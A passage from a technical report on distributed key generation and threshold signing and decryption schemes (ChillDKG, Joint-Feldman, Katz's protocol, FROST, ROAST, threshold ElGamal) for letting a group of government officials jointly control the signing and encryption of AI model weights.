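The list of signatures is called a success certificate. An honest member signs only after checking its share, so a certificate proves that every honest member can compute a correct share. In the nine-member example, members 5 to 8 would refuse to sign, so members 1 to 4 would never receive nine signatures and would not accept the key or pass it to the developer.

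A dishonest coordinator can still send the finished certificate to member 1 alone. Even without an honest majority, this causes a delay but no lasting split, because member 1 can show the certificate to the others at any later time. They will recognise their own signatures and accept the key, even if they saw an error during the run.

This works only if the others have kept what they need. Ruffing and Nick warn that a member who has sent its signature must not conclude from an error that the run failed, and must not erase its long-term secret key, because someone else may hold a certificate and already be using the public key. If member 1 has the only copy of the certificate and its disk fails, nobody can convince the others that the run succeeded unless the coordinator helps. Ruffing and Nick therefore advise getting explicit confirmation from all n members before using the public key.

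A liar can sign without holding a correct share, so the group needs k + f signatures to allow for f liars, as it would in a vote on a dealer's shares. A 6-of-9 group needs all nine signatures to allow for three liars, the most it can tolerate when using the key.

Ruffing (2024) announced the current form of the design in *BIP Draft*. It corrected a flaw in what the certificate's signatures covered. *BIP445* (siv2r, 2026), a proposal for FROST signing, lists the library secp256kfun as implementing ChillDKG. Ruffing and Nick intend ChillDKG only for FROST signatures and warn against combining it with threshold decryption without further analysis, so it suits a release-signing key but is not ready to use for a wrapping key. Other key-generation protocols could end with a similar certificate, but experts would need to review each combination.

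### Naming the member who caused a failure

One member can still stop ChillDKG by withholding a signature or sending a false value. The protocol therefore includes a blame procedure, in which a member who aborts names at least one suspect. Naming a suspect is easy if a proof is invalid, because everyone knows whose it is. If a message does not arrive in time, the member blames whoever should have sent it.

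False shares take more work to trace because the coordinator, to save bandwidth, adds up the encrypted values for each member and sends only the total. In the earlier Joint-Feldman example, the five dealers sent member 3 the values 1, 3, 3, 5 and 9, which add up to 10 modulo 11. If member 5 sends 2 instead of 9, the total becomes 3, and 2³ = 8 does not match the expected commitment, 12. Member 3 then knows that one of the values is false but not which.

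Member 3 can then ask the coordinator for the separate encrypted values and the commitment to each one. The commitments are 2, 8, 8, 9 and 6. The first four values match, but the fifth gives 2² = 4, not 6, so member 3 blames member 5.

But member 5 may be innocent. ChillDKG encrypts a value by adding a secret number to it, so a coordinator who adds 4 to the encrypted value also adds 4 to the decrypted value. This turns a correct 9 into 13, which is 2 modulo 11. Member 3 sees what it would have seen if member 5 had cheated.

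In ChillDKG, an accusation against another member is certain to be right only if the accuser is honest, the network delivered every message correctly and the coordinator followed the rules. Honest members may blame different parties, and in general nobody can verify someone else's accusation. The protocol therefore does not provide identifiable abort, in which all honest members agree on a culprit. Ruffing and Nick acknowledge these limits and describe blame mainly as an aid to manual investigation.

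### The case for stopping

People who design protocols that abort do so deliberately, and their reasons apply to officials as well as to Bitcoin users.

Nick and Ruffing want to allow high quorums, such as a 3-of-4 wallet that should stay secure even if two members are corrupted. Cleve's limit rules out a guaranteed finish in that case, so they see little reason to require an honest majority of everyone. In *Better than Advertised Security for Non-Interactive Threshold Signatures*, Bellare, Crites and colleagues also leave robustness aside so that the quorum need not be small.

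Slow connections are another reason. A robust protocol needs a deadline after which a silent member is treated as faulty. If each round lasts one day and an official's device is offline for two, an honest member is treated as faulty. A protocol that needs everyone can wait. If the group gives up waiting and starts again, it loses time but does not penalise anyone by mistake.

PedPoP's code is also simpler because the protocol has two rounds, instead of the six in the 1999 repair, and has no procedure for judging complaints. With fewer branches, the code has fewer places where an error could leak a share, and independent reviewers can read more of it.

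Finally, everyone knows who the custodians are, unlike anonymous computers on the internet. Their employers can question them, and they can be replaced. Ruffing and Nick argue that people setting up a wallet for large sums would rather stop and examine a silent device than carry on without it. They add that most organisations need a guarantee that they can keep signing, but not a guarantee that the one-time setup will succeed at the first attempt.

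These are good reasons to use ChillDKG for a release-signing key when the group's members broadly want the scheme to work, but they are weaker when someone wants it to fail. Key generation in a 6-of-9 group could be guaranteed to finish even with up to three corrupted members, and the group gives up that guarantee by choosing PedPoP.

The speed argument is also weaker for key generation than for signing. Komlo and Goldberg themselves note that efficiency is not critical when a group creates a long-lived key only once, and that anyone who wants robustness can adapt their protocol to the 1999 design. An unhurried setup also doesn't suit every group, because the arrangement the nine officials were supposed to replace continues until they have a key.

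### Exclusion and disputed blame

If a member stops the run, the group may want to continue without them. Ruffing and Nick object that this weakens the scheme from the start, turning k-of-n into (k − 1)-of-(n − 1). It also gives power to whoever decides that a member is unresponsive, which in ChillDKG would be the coordinator.

In Forethought's nine-state project, excluding one state changes who controls the model, even if the others only mean to work around a broken computer. Suppose Germany's device fails and the other eight continue. If they lower the quorum from 6-of-9 to 5-of-8, the five members of the Five Eyes alliance can open the weights alone, which they could not do before. If they keep the quorum at six, the alliance is still one short, but three refusals now block decryption instead of four, so the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could lock the weights without Germany.

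This objection does not apply equally to every robust protocol. In Joint-Feldman, the group drops a disqualified dealer's contribution to the key, but that dealer can still hold a share because the other dealers have sent it values. An honest official whose device failed halfway through could later collect those values if the senders had kept them. The scheme would remain 6-of-9, with one share temporarily missing. A good protocol lets the group decide separately whether to exclude a member from creating the key and whether to exclude that member from using it.

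The promise that officials can be named and replaced depends on the group naming the right one. A corrupted coordinator who can frame an honest member may get that member replaced by someone more compliant, and could repeat this after every failed run. The accused official's government will probably demand evidence, but a ChillDKG accusation includes none that an outsider can check.

Members can improve the evidence by signing every message they send, including encrypted ones, and keeping every message they receive. A coordinator could not then alter a value without invalidating the sender's signature. Meeting in one room helps when a participant sends nothing, because everyone can see whether an official pressed the button, but not whether the official sabotaged the device or it broke.

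### When an abort is acceptable

A group can safely use a protocol that one member can stop if it follows a few rules:

1. Nobody does anything irreversible until every member has confirmed that they hold a correct share. For a wrapping key, the developer keeps a readable copy of the weights until then. For a signing key, nobody announces the public key.
2. Nobody erases secrets because of an error message alone. Members first agree in writing to abandon the run and confirm that nobody has used its public key.
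3. The group sets a limit on restarts before the first run, investigates each failure before trying again, and records the public values of every aborted run.
4. The quorum and the number of members stay the same after a failure. A rule agreed in advance determines who appoints a replacement, so that nobody can change the balance of control by breaking a device.
5. Nobody loses their place on the strength of the software's accusation alone. The group looks at signed messages, the device and the coordinator's records.
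6. The members agree on a date by which they will switch to a robust protocol if they still have no key.

The last rule matters most when one party prefers the existing arrangement. If the developer keeps sole control until setup succeeds, the officials should use a robust protocol from the start.

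## Choosing a protocol

Several protocols let key generation finish even if a member obstructs it. The choice depends on whether the task needs a shared key at all, what the network guarantees, how many members there are and which kind of key officials want.

### Whether the task needs a shared key

Signing releases often does not require a distributed key generation protocol. Nine officials can each create an ordinary key pair independently. The developer then publishes the nine public keys with a rule that a release is valid only if at least six of the officials have signed it. The Update Framework, an open specification for distributing software updates, works this way. Its metadata lists the keys accepted for signing each kind of file and the number of signatures required.

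Requiring six separate signatures from a list of nine public keys enforces a 6-of-9 rule without distributed key generation, so there is no dealer to trust and no protocol run that could abort. Members can use different devices and independently written software, as long as their signatures follow a common format. They can sign on different days without exchanging messages. Users can also see which six members approved a release, which they can't learn from a threshold signature that looks like an ordinary signature. The group can remove a stolen key from the list.

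Most of the burden falls on whoever checks the signatures. Six signatures on the common curve Edwards25519 take up 384 bytes, which is negligible next to a model of many gigabytes. But each user's software needs the whole list and the rule, and it needs an authentic new list whenever an official leaves. The Update Framework accepts a new master list only if enough holders of keys on the old one have signed it. The software must also check that the signatures come from different keys, or one official could sign six times. Finally, naming the signers exposes them to pressure.

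A joint signing key is worth the trouble if the group wants to hide who signed, or if the checking software cannot change, for example because a chip holds a single public key from the factory. Otherwise, separate signatures are better for releases.

A rule that requires several signatures does not carry over directly to decryption. It works for signing because the user's software counts the signatures and refuses a file with too few. A thief with a stolen file doesn't have to use software that counts approvals, so the encryption itself has to enforce the quorum. If a developer encrypts the file key separately for each official, any one of them can open the weights, but if the developer wraps it in nine layers, one for each official, all nine must take part.

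Shamir's method allows thresholds between one official and all nine. The computer that encrypts the weights can split the file key 6-of-9 and encrypt each share under one official's public key. This makes the computer a dealer, but it is less worrying than a dealer of the wrapping key because it already has the unencrypted weights. It would also generate the file key if the group had a joint wrapping key.

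The drawback is that every encryption is a new dealing. A fault in the program could leave some quorums unable to open a file, so members have to check their shares for every file, rather than just once as with a joint wrapping key. When an official leaves, the successor needs a share for every stored file. This is manageable for a few archived models, but not for a developer who encrypts a new version every day.

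### What the network guarantees

The 1999 repair of Joint-Feldman runs in synchronous rounds, so every message from an honest member must arrive before its round ends. Katz observes that small groups on a local network rely on this assumption in practice, including at companies that sell custody of digital currency. Officials in one room can easily meet these deadlines. But the group treats a member whose message is late as faulty, even if that member is honest, so the fault bound has to cover accidents as well as attacks. A 5-of-9 group that tolerates four faults can survive two attackers and two broken laptops, but not a third attacker as well.

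These protocols also assume a broadcast channel. Katz knows of only one synchronous DKG protocol that does not. He treats broadcast separately from the problem of finishing the run because finishing is difficult even when broadcast works, but implementers have to solve both. Danny Dolev and Raymond Strong showed in 1983 that members can create a broadcast channel by signing and forwarding one another's messages, however many of them are corrupted. Their method takes f + 1 rounds, so with four corrupted members each broadcast takes five rounds and a six-round protocol could take thirty. If the members meet in person, a projector that shows every message to the whole room provides broadcast immediately.

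Deadlines are harder to choose when the members are officials in nine capitals. Short deadlines exclude honest members with poor connections, and long ones let an attacker slow every round. An asynchronous protocol has no deadlines and assumes only that messages between honest members arrive eventually. Kate and Goldberg designed a protocol along these lines in *Distributed Key Generation for the Internet*. They point out that an attacker who knows a deadline can delay each message until just before it, whereas their protocol moves on as soon as enough messages have arrived.

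Without a deadline, however, members cannot tell a slow dealer from a silent one, and they may add up different sets of contributions. In the earlier Joint-Feldman run, suppose dealer 5's values reach member 3 promptly but are slow to reach members 1 and 2. Members 1 and 2 add up the other four values and get 7 and 8, while member 3 adds up all five and gets 10. Together they recover 3·7 − 3·8 + 10 = 7, but the key is 5 with dealer 5's contribution and 9 without it.

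Members need to agree on one list of dealings, and asynchronous agreement usually requires that fewer than a third of the members are corrupted. In a group of nine with two corrupted members, a member can't wait for more than seven replies, because the corrupted members may never respond. Any two members who each collect seven replies will have heard from at least five of the same members. At least three of those five are honest and gave both the same answer. With three corrupted members, a member can't wait for more than six replies, and two sets of six may have only three members in common. All three could be corrupted and have given different answers to the two members collecting replies.

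Kate and Goldberg relax this limit for members who are only offline, since a crashed computer doesn't send false messages or reveal its share. With b corrupted members and c crashed or disconnected ones, their protocol needs n to be at least 3b + 2c + 1. A group of nine can therefore tolerate two corrupted members and one disconnected one, whereas counting the disconnected member as corrupted would require a group of ten. Delays never cause the protocol to give a wrong result, but it finishes only if they don't keep growing indefinitely.

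These protocols have a quorum of only b + 1, where b is the fault bound, so a group of nine has a quorum of three. A 3-of-9 key is too easy to steal if it protects a valuable model, and a quorum of five would require thirteen members even if none ever went offline. Custodians therefore need a protocol whose quorum can exceed the fault bound by more than one.

A high quorum makes dealing harder. Suppose nine members want a quorum of six and two of them are corrupted. The group has to move on after seven members confirm their shares, of whom perhaps only five are honest. If the dealer sent nothing to the other two honest members, the five cannot work out the missing shares, because that takes six points. A dealing that anyone can verify avoids this, since members can check all nine shares without relying on confirmations. *Asynchronous Verifiable and Complete Secret Sharing* (Bruneau-Queyreix,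 Zivojinovic and colleagues, 2026) compares seven recent asynchronous sharing protocols, some of which allow such high quorums. One of them, SimplAVSS, has publicly verifiable dealings.

All seven protocols were implemented in a common framework and run with both an honest and a faulty dealer. No protocol was best on every measure. Those that postpone slow checks until someone complains were fast with an honest dealer but slowed sharply with a faulty one. Since speed matters little for a one-time setup, officials should choose a protocol by how it performs with a faulty dealer.

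The Chainlink protocol by Breidenbach and colleagues relies on a separate service for agreement. Dealers communicate only by posting to an ordered log, where everyone reads the same messages in the same order. An attacker may influence that order, but all honest dealers apply the same rules to the same log, so they arrive at the same list of dealings. The members who receive shares do not have to send anything or read the log themselves, so an official could receive a share on a device that never connects to a network.

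The quorum can be any number below n. The designers typically assume that it is also smaller than the number of honest members, so a 6-of-9 group can finish with two corrupted members, though in principle it could tolerate three. The limit of one third also returns if the nine members run the log themselves. This affects secrecy too, because the security proof assumes a working log. Five corrupted operators could show different members different logs, and the proof would no longer apply.

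A group that wants secrecy against five corrupted members therefore needs a log that others run, such as a blockchain. The group then depends on the log's operators, and a public log may keep the encrypted shares available to thieves indefinitely.

### How many rounds and how many members

Officials who can meet, and who accept a quorum of five out of nine, can use a synchronous protocol that survives four corrupted members. The 1999 repair takes six rounds. Katz's paper describes three protocols that create a key in two, each with a different requirement:

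- One requires every member to have authentic copies of the others' public keys, and all of them to have a common reference string. This is a public random string that the members use to make and check zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a hidden value is correct without revealing it.
- Another requires only the reference string. For more than six members, however, it depends on a form of group key exchange that cryptographers can build only from strong assumptions. Katz presents it mainly to show how hard it would be to prove such protocols impossible.
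- The last needs one preparatory round and a hash function that the proof treats as ideal.

A reference string can reintroduce the need for a trusted party. In many proof systems, someone who generates the string in a special way obtains a secret that lets them forge proofs. Officials who choose such a protocol need to know who made the string, just as users of the 1999 repair need to know who chose the second generator.

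The protocol with the preparatory round avoids this problem, and Katz considers it a competitive choice for the small groups common in practice. Katz (2023), in *Distributed Key Generation (DKG) in the Discrete-Logarithm Setting*, sets out the steps. It gives a secret seed to every possible group of n − t members, where t is the largest number that may be corrupted:

1. In the preparatory round, one designated member of each group draws a seed and sends it privately to the others in that group.
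2. To create a key, members feed each of their seeds and a label for the key into a fixed function, which produces a random-looking number. They raise g to the power of that number and broadcast a hash of the result.
3. If all members of a group have broadcast the same hash, the group counts. Its members then broadcast the value behind the hash.
4. The public key is the product of these values over all groups that count. Each member computes a share from the numbers it knows, using public weights.

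For example, three members with a quorum of two might use the toy group, where g = 2. The possible pairs of members are {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3}. If their seeds produce 4, 9 and 3, the private key is 4 + 9 + 3 = 16, which is 5 modulo 11. The pairs publish 2⁴ = 16, 2⁹ = 6 and 2³ = 8, all modulo 23. The product of these values is 9 modulo 23, which is the matching public key.

Each group has a straight line that equals 1 at position 0 and 0 at the position of the member outside the group. For the group {1, 2}, that line is 1 − X/3. To compute its share, a member multiplies each of its groups' numbers by the value of that group's line at the member's position, then adds the results. Modulo 11, member 1's multipliers are 8 for its first group and 6 for its second, so its share is 4·8 + 9·6 = 86, or 9 modulo 11. Members 2 and 3 get 2 and 6 in the same way. The three shares lie on the line 5 +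 4X modulo 11, so any two members can use the key.

If member 1 is corrupted, it knows the numbers 4 and 9 but not 3. It can broadcast a false hash to remove its own groups from the sum, but it has to decide while the value from {2, 3} is still hidden behind a hash. Once members start publishing values, member 1 gains nothing by staying silent, because every group still in the sum has an honest member who can publish its value. The same reasoning works with more members, because at least one group is always entirely honest and, with an honest majority, every group has at least one honest member.

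The protocol has no complaints, no disqualifications and no zero-knowledge proofs, which makes the code easier to review than that of the 1999 repair. Its cost grows with the number of possible groups, which equals the number of ways to choose t members out of n:

| Scheme | Secrecy bound, t | Groups | Seeds each member holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-of-5 | 2 | 10 | 6 |
| 4-of-7 | 3 | 35 | 20 |
| 5-of-9 | 4 | 126 | 70 |
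| 7-of-13 | 6 | 1,716 | 924 |
| 13-of-25 | 12 | 5,200,300 | 2,704,156 |

Seventy seeds fit easily on a smart card, but 2.7 million would be impractical.

The members can reuse their seeds to create any number of further keys in two rounds each. This is convenient for a signing key that the group replaces every year, but a thief who obtains the seeds of five members in a 5-of-9 group can compute every key that the group has made or will make from those seeds. Members who replace a key because they fear a theft should therefore draw new seeds as well, which brings the total back to three rounds.

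Simpler code is a better reason than fewer rounds to choose this protocol over the 1999 repair. Katz says that a small change makes the protocol provably secure against an adaptive adversary, which chooses which parties to corrupt as the protocol runs.

### Elliptic-curve keys and lattice keys

All these protocols create keys whose secrecy depends on the difficulty of computing discrete logarithms, usually on an elliptic curve. Such keys are easy to create jointly because every exponent is an equally good private key, so a sum of random contributions is itself a random key.

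Lattice keys, which should resist quantum computers, are harder to generate jointly. A private key in ML-DSA, the lattice signature scheme NIST has standardised, is a long list of small numbers. At the middle of the scheme's three strengths, each number is between −4 and 4. If nine members each contributed a list and added them up, the totals would range from −36 to 36 and cluster around zero. The sum would not be a usable ML-DSA key, because the signing procedure relies on the original limit to stop signatures from revealing the key.

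Taking remainders modulo 9 would bring the totals back into range and make every value equally likely. But members hold their shares modulo 8,380,417, so finding the remainder modulo 9 of a total that nobody knows requires secure multiparty computation, a general technique that takes many more messages. A cheating member might also contribute a large number. The shares of that number would look as random as any others, so each dealer has to prove that its hidden numbers are small.

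Kao (2026), in *FIPS 204-Compatible Threshold ML-DSA via Shamir Nonce DKG*, a paper from the company Codebat Technologies, describes joint signing for groups from 2-of-3 to 32-of-45. The "DKG" in the title refers only to the random numbers that members jointly generate for each signature. A trusted dealer still creates the long-term key. Kao calls key generation with verifiably small shares an open problem, and lists two rival schemes that need no dealer but are limited to quorums of six or fewer.

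*TALUS* (Kao and Chang, 2026) needs no dealer because it uses the key generation from Quorus, another threshold ML-DSA scheme. With an honest majority, members can sign in two rounds after some preparation, and standard software accepts the signatures. However, each signature leaks a little about the key. The paper describes an attack that recovers the key after about a billion signatures, and it requires the group to create a new key after about 16,000.

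A developer who signs one release a day would take more than forty years to reach that limit. The scheme's newness is a greater concern. The paper proves that active attackers cannot forge signatures if key generation is ideal, but it proves the privacy of the members' messages only against passive attackers. Both papers have the same lead author, so neither independently confirms the other.

For a signing key, the group can wait for this work to mature, then replace the key before a large quantum computer exists. Separate signatures are even simpler, because each official can adopt ordinary ML-DSA without a threshold protocol.

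Protecting the wrapping key against quantum computers cannot be delayed in the same way, because a thief can copy the encrypted weights now and decrypt them once a quantum computer can break the key. By then the model may have lost its commercial value, but any dangerous knowledge in it may not be obsolete. Brandão and Peralta report that NIST plans to disallow its quantum-vulnerable signature and public-key encryption standards by 2035, except in combination with a quantum-resistant scheme. An archive that must stay secret after 2035 should not depend on an elliptic-curve wrapping key alone.

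A joint lattice wrapping key is not an easy substitute. Brandão and Peralta think running NIST's full standard decryption procedures jointly is likely to be impractical, because they include hashing and similar steps that require heavy computation when done on shares. Their call focuses on the simpler encryption step inside ML-KEM, the lattice standard for exchanging keys.

For a small archive, sharing each file key separately avoids the problem if the computer encrypts each official's share with that official's ML-KEM key. As far as anyone knows, every component then resists quantum attack.

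Brandão and Peralta warn that using an elliptic-curve commitment to check shares of an otherwise quantum-resistant key can make the whole scheme vulnerable to quantum attacks. Feldman's commitments have this flaw, but Pedersen's masked ones do not.

An eavesdropper could record the private values that members send each other during key generation and decrypt them years later. If the connections use only elliptic-curve encryption, a quantum computer could eventually reveal the shares of any key, including a lattice key. Members can use quantum-resistant connections, or meet in person and exchange the values by cable.

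### What NIST has and has not settled

NIST has no standard for threshold key generation yet. Submissions to the January 2026 call by Brandão and Peralta must include a specification, open-source code, test results and notes on patents. The call is meant to collect reference material that may lead to later recommendations.

The call requires a proof that each threshold scheme protects its critical properties, such as the secrecy of the key, against active adversaries. For adaptive adversaries, it requires only a technical argument, although a proof is strongly preferred. The argument is meant to rule out schemes that are secure only if the attacker chooses its targets in advance. For example, suppose a hundred people draw lots to choose five key-holders. An attacker who had bribed ten of the hundred beforehand would probably control few of the five, but one who waited for the draw could bribe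 the key-holders directly.

Designers must also explain what fails if more members are corrupted than the scheme allows. Officials can ask a supplier for the same explanation.

NIST lists 60 previews, which are short plans for later submissions. Several cover key generation:

| Preview | Subject | Team reports possible patent claims |
|---|---|---|
| TORTL | Key generation for elliptic-curve and lattice keys | Yes |
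| PiVer | Verifiable secret sharing | No |
| DKLs | Key generation and ECDSA signing | No |
| Quorus | ML-DSA signing and key generation | No |
| Mithril | ML-DSA signing and key generation | Yes |
| TALUS | ML-DSA signing and key generation | Yes |

TORTL is the only preview devoted entirely to key generation. It is especially relevant to custodians because it covers both kinds of key, but its status as a preview does not mean it has been endorsed.

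In its call, NIST originally set a deadline of 19 October 2026 for complete submissions and expected to publish a first report on them in about 2027. It later said that it would confirm the deadlines only after the third round of preview talks. Those talks ended on 13 October, but NIST's project page still listed no date afterwards. NIST has not yet standardised any DKG, so a supplier who advertises a "NIST-standard" DKG is making a false claim, even if the DKG creates keys of a type that NIST has standardised.

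### The options for nine members

Separate signatures are the natural starting point for releases. Sharing each file key under quantum-resistant encryption is safer for a few archived models that must stay secret for decades. A joint wrapping key suits a developer who encrypts often and can accept the quantum risk. Officials who can meet should then consider a 5-of-9 key with either Katz's small-group protocol or the 1999 repair. Those who cannot meet, or who insist on 6-of-9, should first consider a protocol that runs over an ordered log.

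| Option | Communication it assumes | Quorum with nine members | Faulty members tolerated during setup | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate signatures | None between members | Any | No joint setup | Users need a list of keys; works only for signing |
| Separate sharing of each file key | Delivery of shares to each member | Any | No joint setup | Members must check every file; works only for decryption |
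| 1999 repair of Joint-Feldman | Synchronous rounds and broadcast | Up to 5 | 4 | Six rounds and complaint handling |
| Katz's small-group protocol | Synchronous rounds and broadcast | 5 | 4 | 126 seeds; three rounds for the first key |
| Katz's protocol with public keys and a reference string | Synchronous rounds and broadcast | Up to 5 | 4 | Zero-knowledge proofs and a trustworthy string |
| Kate and Goldberg's protocol | Eventual delivery | 3 | 2 corrupted and 1 offline | Quorum too low for most custody |
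| Chainlink protocol of Breidenbach and colleagues | Ordered log | Up to 6 with two corrupted members | 2 | Depends on whoever runs the log |
| ChillDKG | Coordinator who relays messages | Any | 0 | One member can stop it; intended only for FROST signing keys |

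## Signing a release and unlocking the weights

Robust key generation gives the honest members sound shares, but one member may still be able to block their use, depending on the signing and decryption protocols. Suppose nine officials obtain a 5-of-9 signing key from the 1999 repair, even though four of them obstruct every round. They then try to sign a release with FROST. The software picks five signers, one of them doesn't answer, and the session produces no signature.

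### FROST's two rounds

A single signer makes a Schnorr signature much as a PedPoP member proves knowledge of a contribution. The signer draws a secret random number k, called a nonce, and computes R = g^k. The signer then hashes R, the public key and the message to get a challenge c, and computes z = k + c·x. The signature is the pair (R, z). Anyone can check that g^z equals R · y^c.

In FROST nobody knows k or x. Each signer supplies a part of both:

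1. Each signer draws two nonces, d and e, keeps them secret, and sends g^d and g^e to a coordinator.
2. The coordinator sends every signer the message and the full list of these values.
3. Each signer hashes the message and the list to get a binding factor for every signer. A signer's combined nonce is d plus e times that signer's binding factor. R is g raised to the sum of the combined nonces, which everyone can compute from the list.
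4. Each signer computes the challenge c, sends the coordinator an answer, and deletes both nonces. The answer is the combined nonce plus c times the signer's weight times the signer's share.
5. The coordinator adds up the answers to get z.

Step 1 is the first round, and steps 2 to 4 are the second. The table shows members 1, 2 and 3 signing with the toy key, whose public half is 9. Their weights are 3, −3 and 1. The binding factors and the challenge, 7, stand in for the outputs of a hash function.

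| Member | Share | Nonces d and e | Values sent, 2^d and 2^e | Binding factor | Combined nonce | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 and 5 | 4 and 9 | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| 2 | 8 | 7 and 1 | 13 and 2 | 6 | 2 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 4 and 6 | 16 and 18 | 2 | 5 | 9 |

The combined nonces add up to 13, or 2 modulo 11, so R is 2² = 4. The answers add up to 26, or 4 modulo 11. The signature is therefore (4, 4), and it passes the ordinary check because 2⁴ and 4 · 9⁷ are both 16 modulo 23.

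The coordinator can also check each answer separately, using the commitments to the shares that key generation produced. Member 1's commitment is 12, and its combined nonce gives 2⁶ = 18. Its answer, 7, is right because 2⁷ and 18 · 12^(7·3) are both 13. If member 3 sent 8 instead of 9, the coordinator would get 2⁸ = 3 where it expected 6, and would know that member 3's answer was wrong. Connolly and colleagues recommend checking the finished signature first. It is valid whenever all the answers are, so the coordinator has to check individual answers only if the signature fails. The coordinator also needs authenticated connections, or an impostor could send false answers in member 3's name.

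The second nonce and the binding factor prevent a forgery that threatened earlier schemes. Komlo and Goldberg describe how an attacker opens many signing sessions at once and looks for a forbidden message whose challenge equals the sum of the challenges in those sessions. The sum of an honest member's answers is then that member's answer for the forbidden message. Later work made the attack fast once the number of open sessions exceeds the number of bits in the group's order, about 250 for common curves. In FROST, each answer depends on the exact message and list of signers, so adding answers from different sessions no longer gives a valid answer for the forbidden message.

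Nonces need as much protection as shares. Someone who learns that member 1's combined nonce was 6 can subtract it from the answer, 7, and divide by 7·3 to get the share, 10. Reusing nonces can also expose the share. Each answer is an equation in three unknowns (d, e and the share), so three answers with the same pair of nonces reveal it. A device could reuse nonces by accident if a technician restores it from a backup that contains nonces it has already used. Custodians should exclude nonces from backups. Connolly and colleagues suggest that the coordinator can also keep a list of used values and refuse repeats.

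### Why one silent signer stalls a session

If members 1 and 2 have answered but member 3 has not, member 4 cannot take member 3's place. R includes member 3's nonces, the challenge depends on R, and the weights 3 and −3 are correct only for a quorum of members 1, 2 and 3. The two answers are useless without the third, so members 1 and 2 have to start again with fresh nonces.

FROST can identify a member who sends a false answer, but it is not robust in the sense used for key generation. Connolly and colleagues leave it to each application to detect members who don't respond and deal with them, for example by leaving them out of later sessions.

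A coordinator could set a deadline and replace any member who misses it, but deadlines are as hard to choose here as in key generation. The coordinator could instead run a session for every possible quorum, so that at least one session is sure to have only willing members. That takes 84 sessions in a 6-of-9 group and 1,365 in an 11-of-15 group.

### How ROAST restores progress

Ruffing, in *ROAST*, describes a way to finish without deadlines and with far fewer sessions. ROAST leaves FROST's cryptography alone and changes only how the coordinator schedules sessions:

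- A member who owes an answer in one session does not join another.
- Each answer comes with fresh values of g^d and g^e, so the member is ready for the next session.
- As soon as k members are ready, the coordinator starts a session with them.
- Old sessions stay open, and the coordinator uses the first signature that any session produces.

In a 3-of-5 group, members 4 and 5 might try to block a signature. Members 1, 2 and 4 are ready first, so the coordinator starts a session with them. Members 1 and 2 answer, but member 4 stays silent. Member 5 is ready next, so the coordinator starts a second session with members 1, 2 and 5, but member 5 also stays silent. When member 3 comes online, the coordinator starts a third session with members 1, 2 and 3, which finishes. If member 4 was just slow and answers in the meantime, the first session finishes instead.

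An obstructive member can hold up only one session. If k members are willing to sign, at most n − k can obstruct, so one of the first n − k + 1 sessions must succeed. A 6-of-9 group needs at most four sessions and a 5-of-9 group at most five.

Ruffing's team tested an unoptimised prototype with the coordinator in San Francisco and the signers in Frankfurt. Even when the faulty signers colluded to spoil as many sessions as possible, an 11-of-15 group finished in about one second and a 67-of-100 group in about seven. Both times are far shorter than officials will need to read the release documents.

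A dishonest coordinator can still block the signing by doing nothing. To avoid this, n − k + 1 members can act as coordinators at the same time, each running its own copy of ROAST. At least one of them is honest, so its copy will finish. Members then answer in several sessions at once, which is safe because of FROST's binding factors.

ROAST may require several responses from a member for the same release, but an official should have to approve it only once. The member's device can store the approved message and respond automatically in any later session for that message. If the device requires a new button press each time, officials may get used to pressing without reading.

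### What members check before they sign

The coordinator chooses the message to be signed, although it cannot forge a signature. If officials approve whatever appears on their screens, anyone who controls the coordinator can get any file released. Komlo and Goldberg assume that every signer checks the message before signing, and Connolly and colleagues recommend checks so that signers do not act as "signing oracles for arbitrary messages".

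For a model release, the signed message can be a manifest that lists the hash of every file. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format that keeps the signature in a separate file, so the publisher does not have to repackage the model. The manifest can include the weights, configuration files, datasets and the tokenizer, which splits text into the units the model processes.

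Members first need to know that the digests belong to the files the developer will release. If one of the developer's servers computes them and sends the result to all nine officials, an intruder on that server can deceive the whole quorum. Several members should have their own technicians compute the digests independently. The technicians can work inside the developer's data centre, so no copy of the weights has to leave. At one gigabyte a second, hashing a two-terabyte model takes just over half an hour.

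The evaluation record has to refer to the same digests. Otherwise a developer could test one version and release another, perhaps after further training had weakened its safeguards. The evaluators should compute the digest of the model they tested, include it in their report and sign the report. Members can then compare that digest with the one in the manifest and check that the results meet their conditions for release. If the developer plans to publish a compressed copy, the evaluators need to test that copy too.

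Maruseac and colleagues describe an optional section for annotations in the format, but it was not yet supported in June 2025. Until a tool supports it, the developer can include the evaluation record as a file in the release, so that the manifest lists its digest and the quorum's signature covers it. If the record is confidential, the developer can publish only its digest, so that auditors can later confirm which document the members saw.

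Officials who sign this manifest do not become responsible for the accuracy of the tests. Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026) treats signed statements about models as claims, and users decide whose claims they trust before they check the signature. Evaluators can claim that a model with a given digest got certain test results, while the quorum claims only that it authorised the release. If the results are false, users know to doubt the evaluators' later claims.

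A signature also doesn't expire on its own. If the group withdraws a flawed release, the old signature still verifies, and someone could present the old files as current. The manifest should therefore include a version number and an expiry date, and the checking software has to enforce both.

Finally, the signature must be a type that this software accepts. *Introduction to sigstore's model signing tool*, by hsiangjenli, reports that the Sigstore tool signs with ECDSA when given a private key, whereas FROST produces Schnorr signatures. Connolly and colleagues specify a version of FROST whose signatures work as Ed25519, a standard Schnorr-type signature. Trail of Bits' *Building cryptographic agility into Sigstore* (2026) reports that operators of Sigstore's services can now choose which algorithms to accept, including Ed25519 alone. That makes a FROST signature more practical, but it could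 still fail verification because a variant of Ed25519 that hashes the message first uses a different check. A group should sign a test file and verify it with its users' software before announcing a public key.

Some developers already sign models under a single identity. IBM's *Signature verification* tells users to check that the signature on one of its models came from a particular IBM email address. The signature is therefore only as secure as that account. A quorum could instead sign with a split key, and users would check the signature against the quorum's public key rather than the email address.

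### Unlocking a file key

Decryption with a split key can be robust without a scheme like ROAST. With threshold ElGamal encryption and the toy wrapping key, x = 5 and y = 9, the developer's computer encrypts the file key as follows:

1. It draws a random number r, here 3, and computes 2³ = 8 and 9³ = 16 modulo 23. The number 16 is the wrapping value.
2. It hashes the wrapping value to make a key for a conventional cipher, and encrypts the file key with it.
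3. It stores the 8 next to the encrypted file key and erases r, the wrapping value and the unencrypted file key.

Someone who knew the private key could recover the wrapping value as 8⁵ = 16. Instead, each member raises 8 to the power of their share. Members 1, 2 and 3 hold 10, 8 and 10, so they publish 3, 4 and 3. With the usual weights as exponents, these combine to

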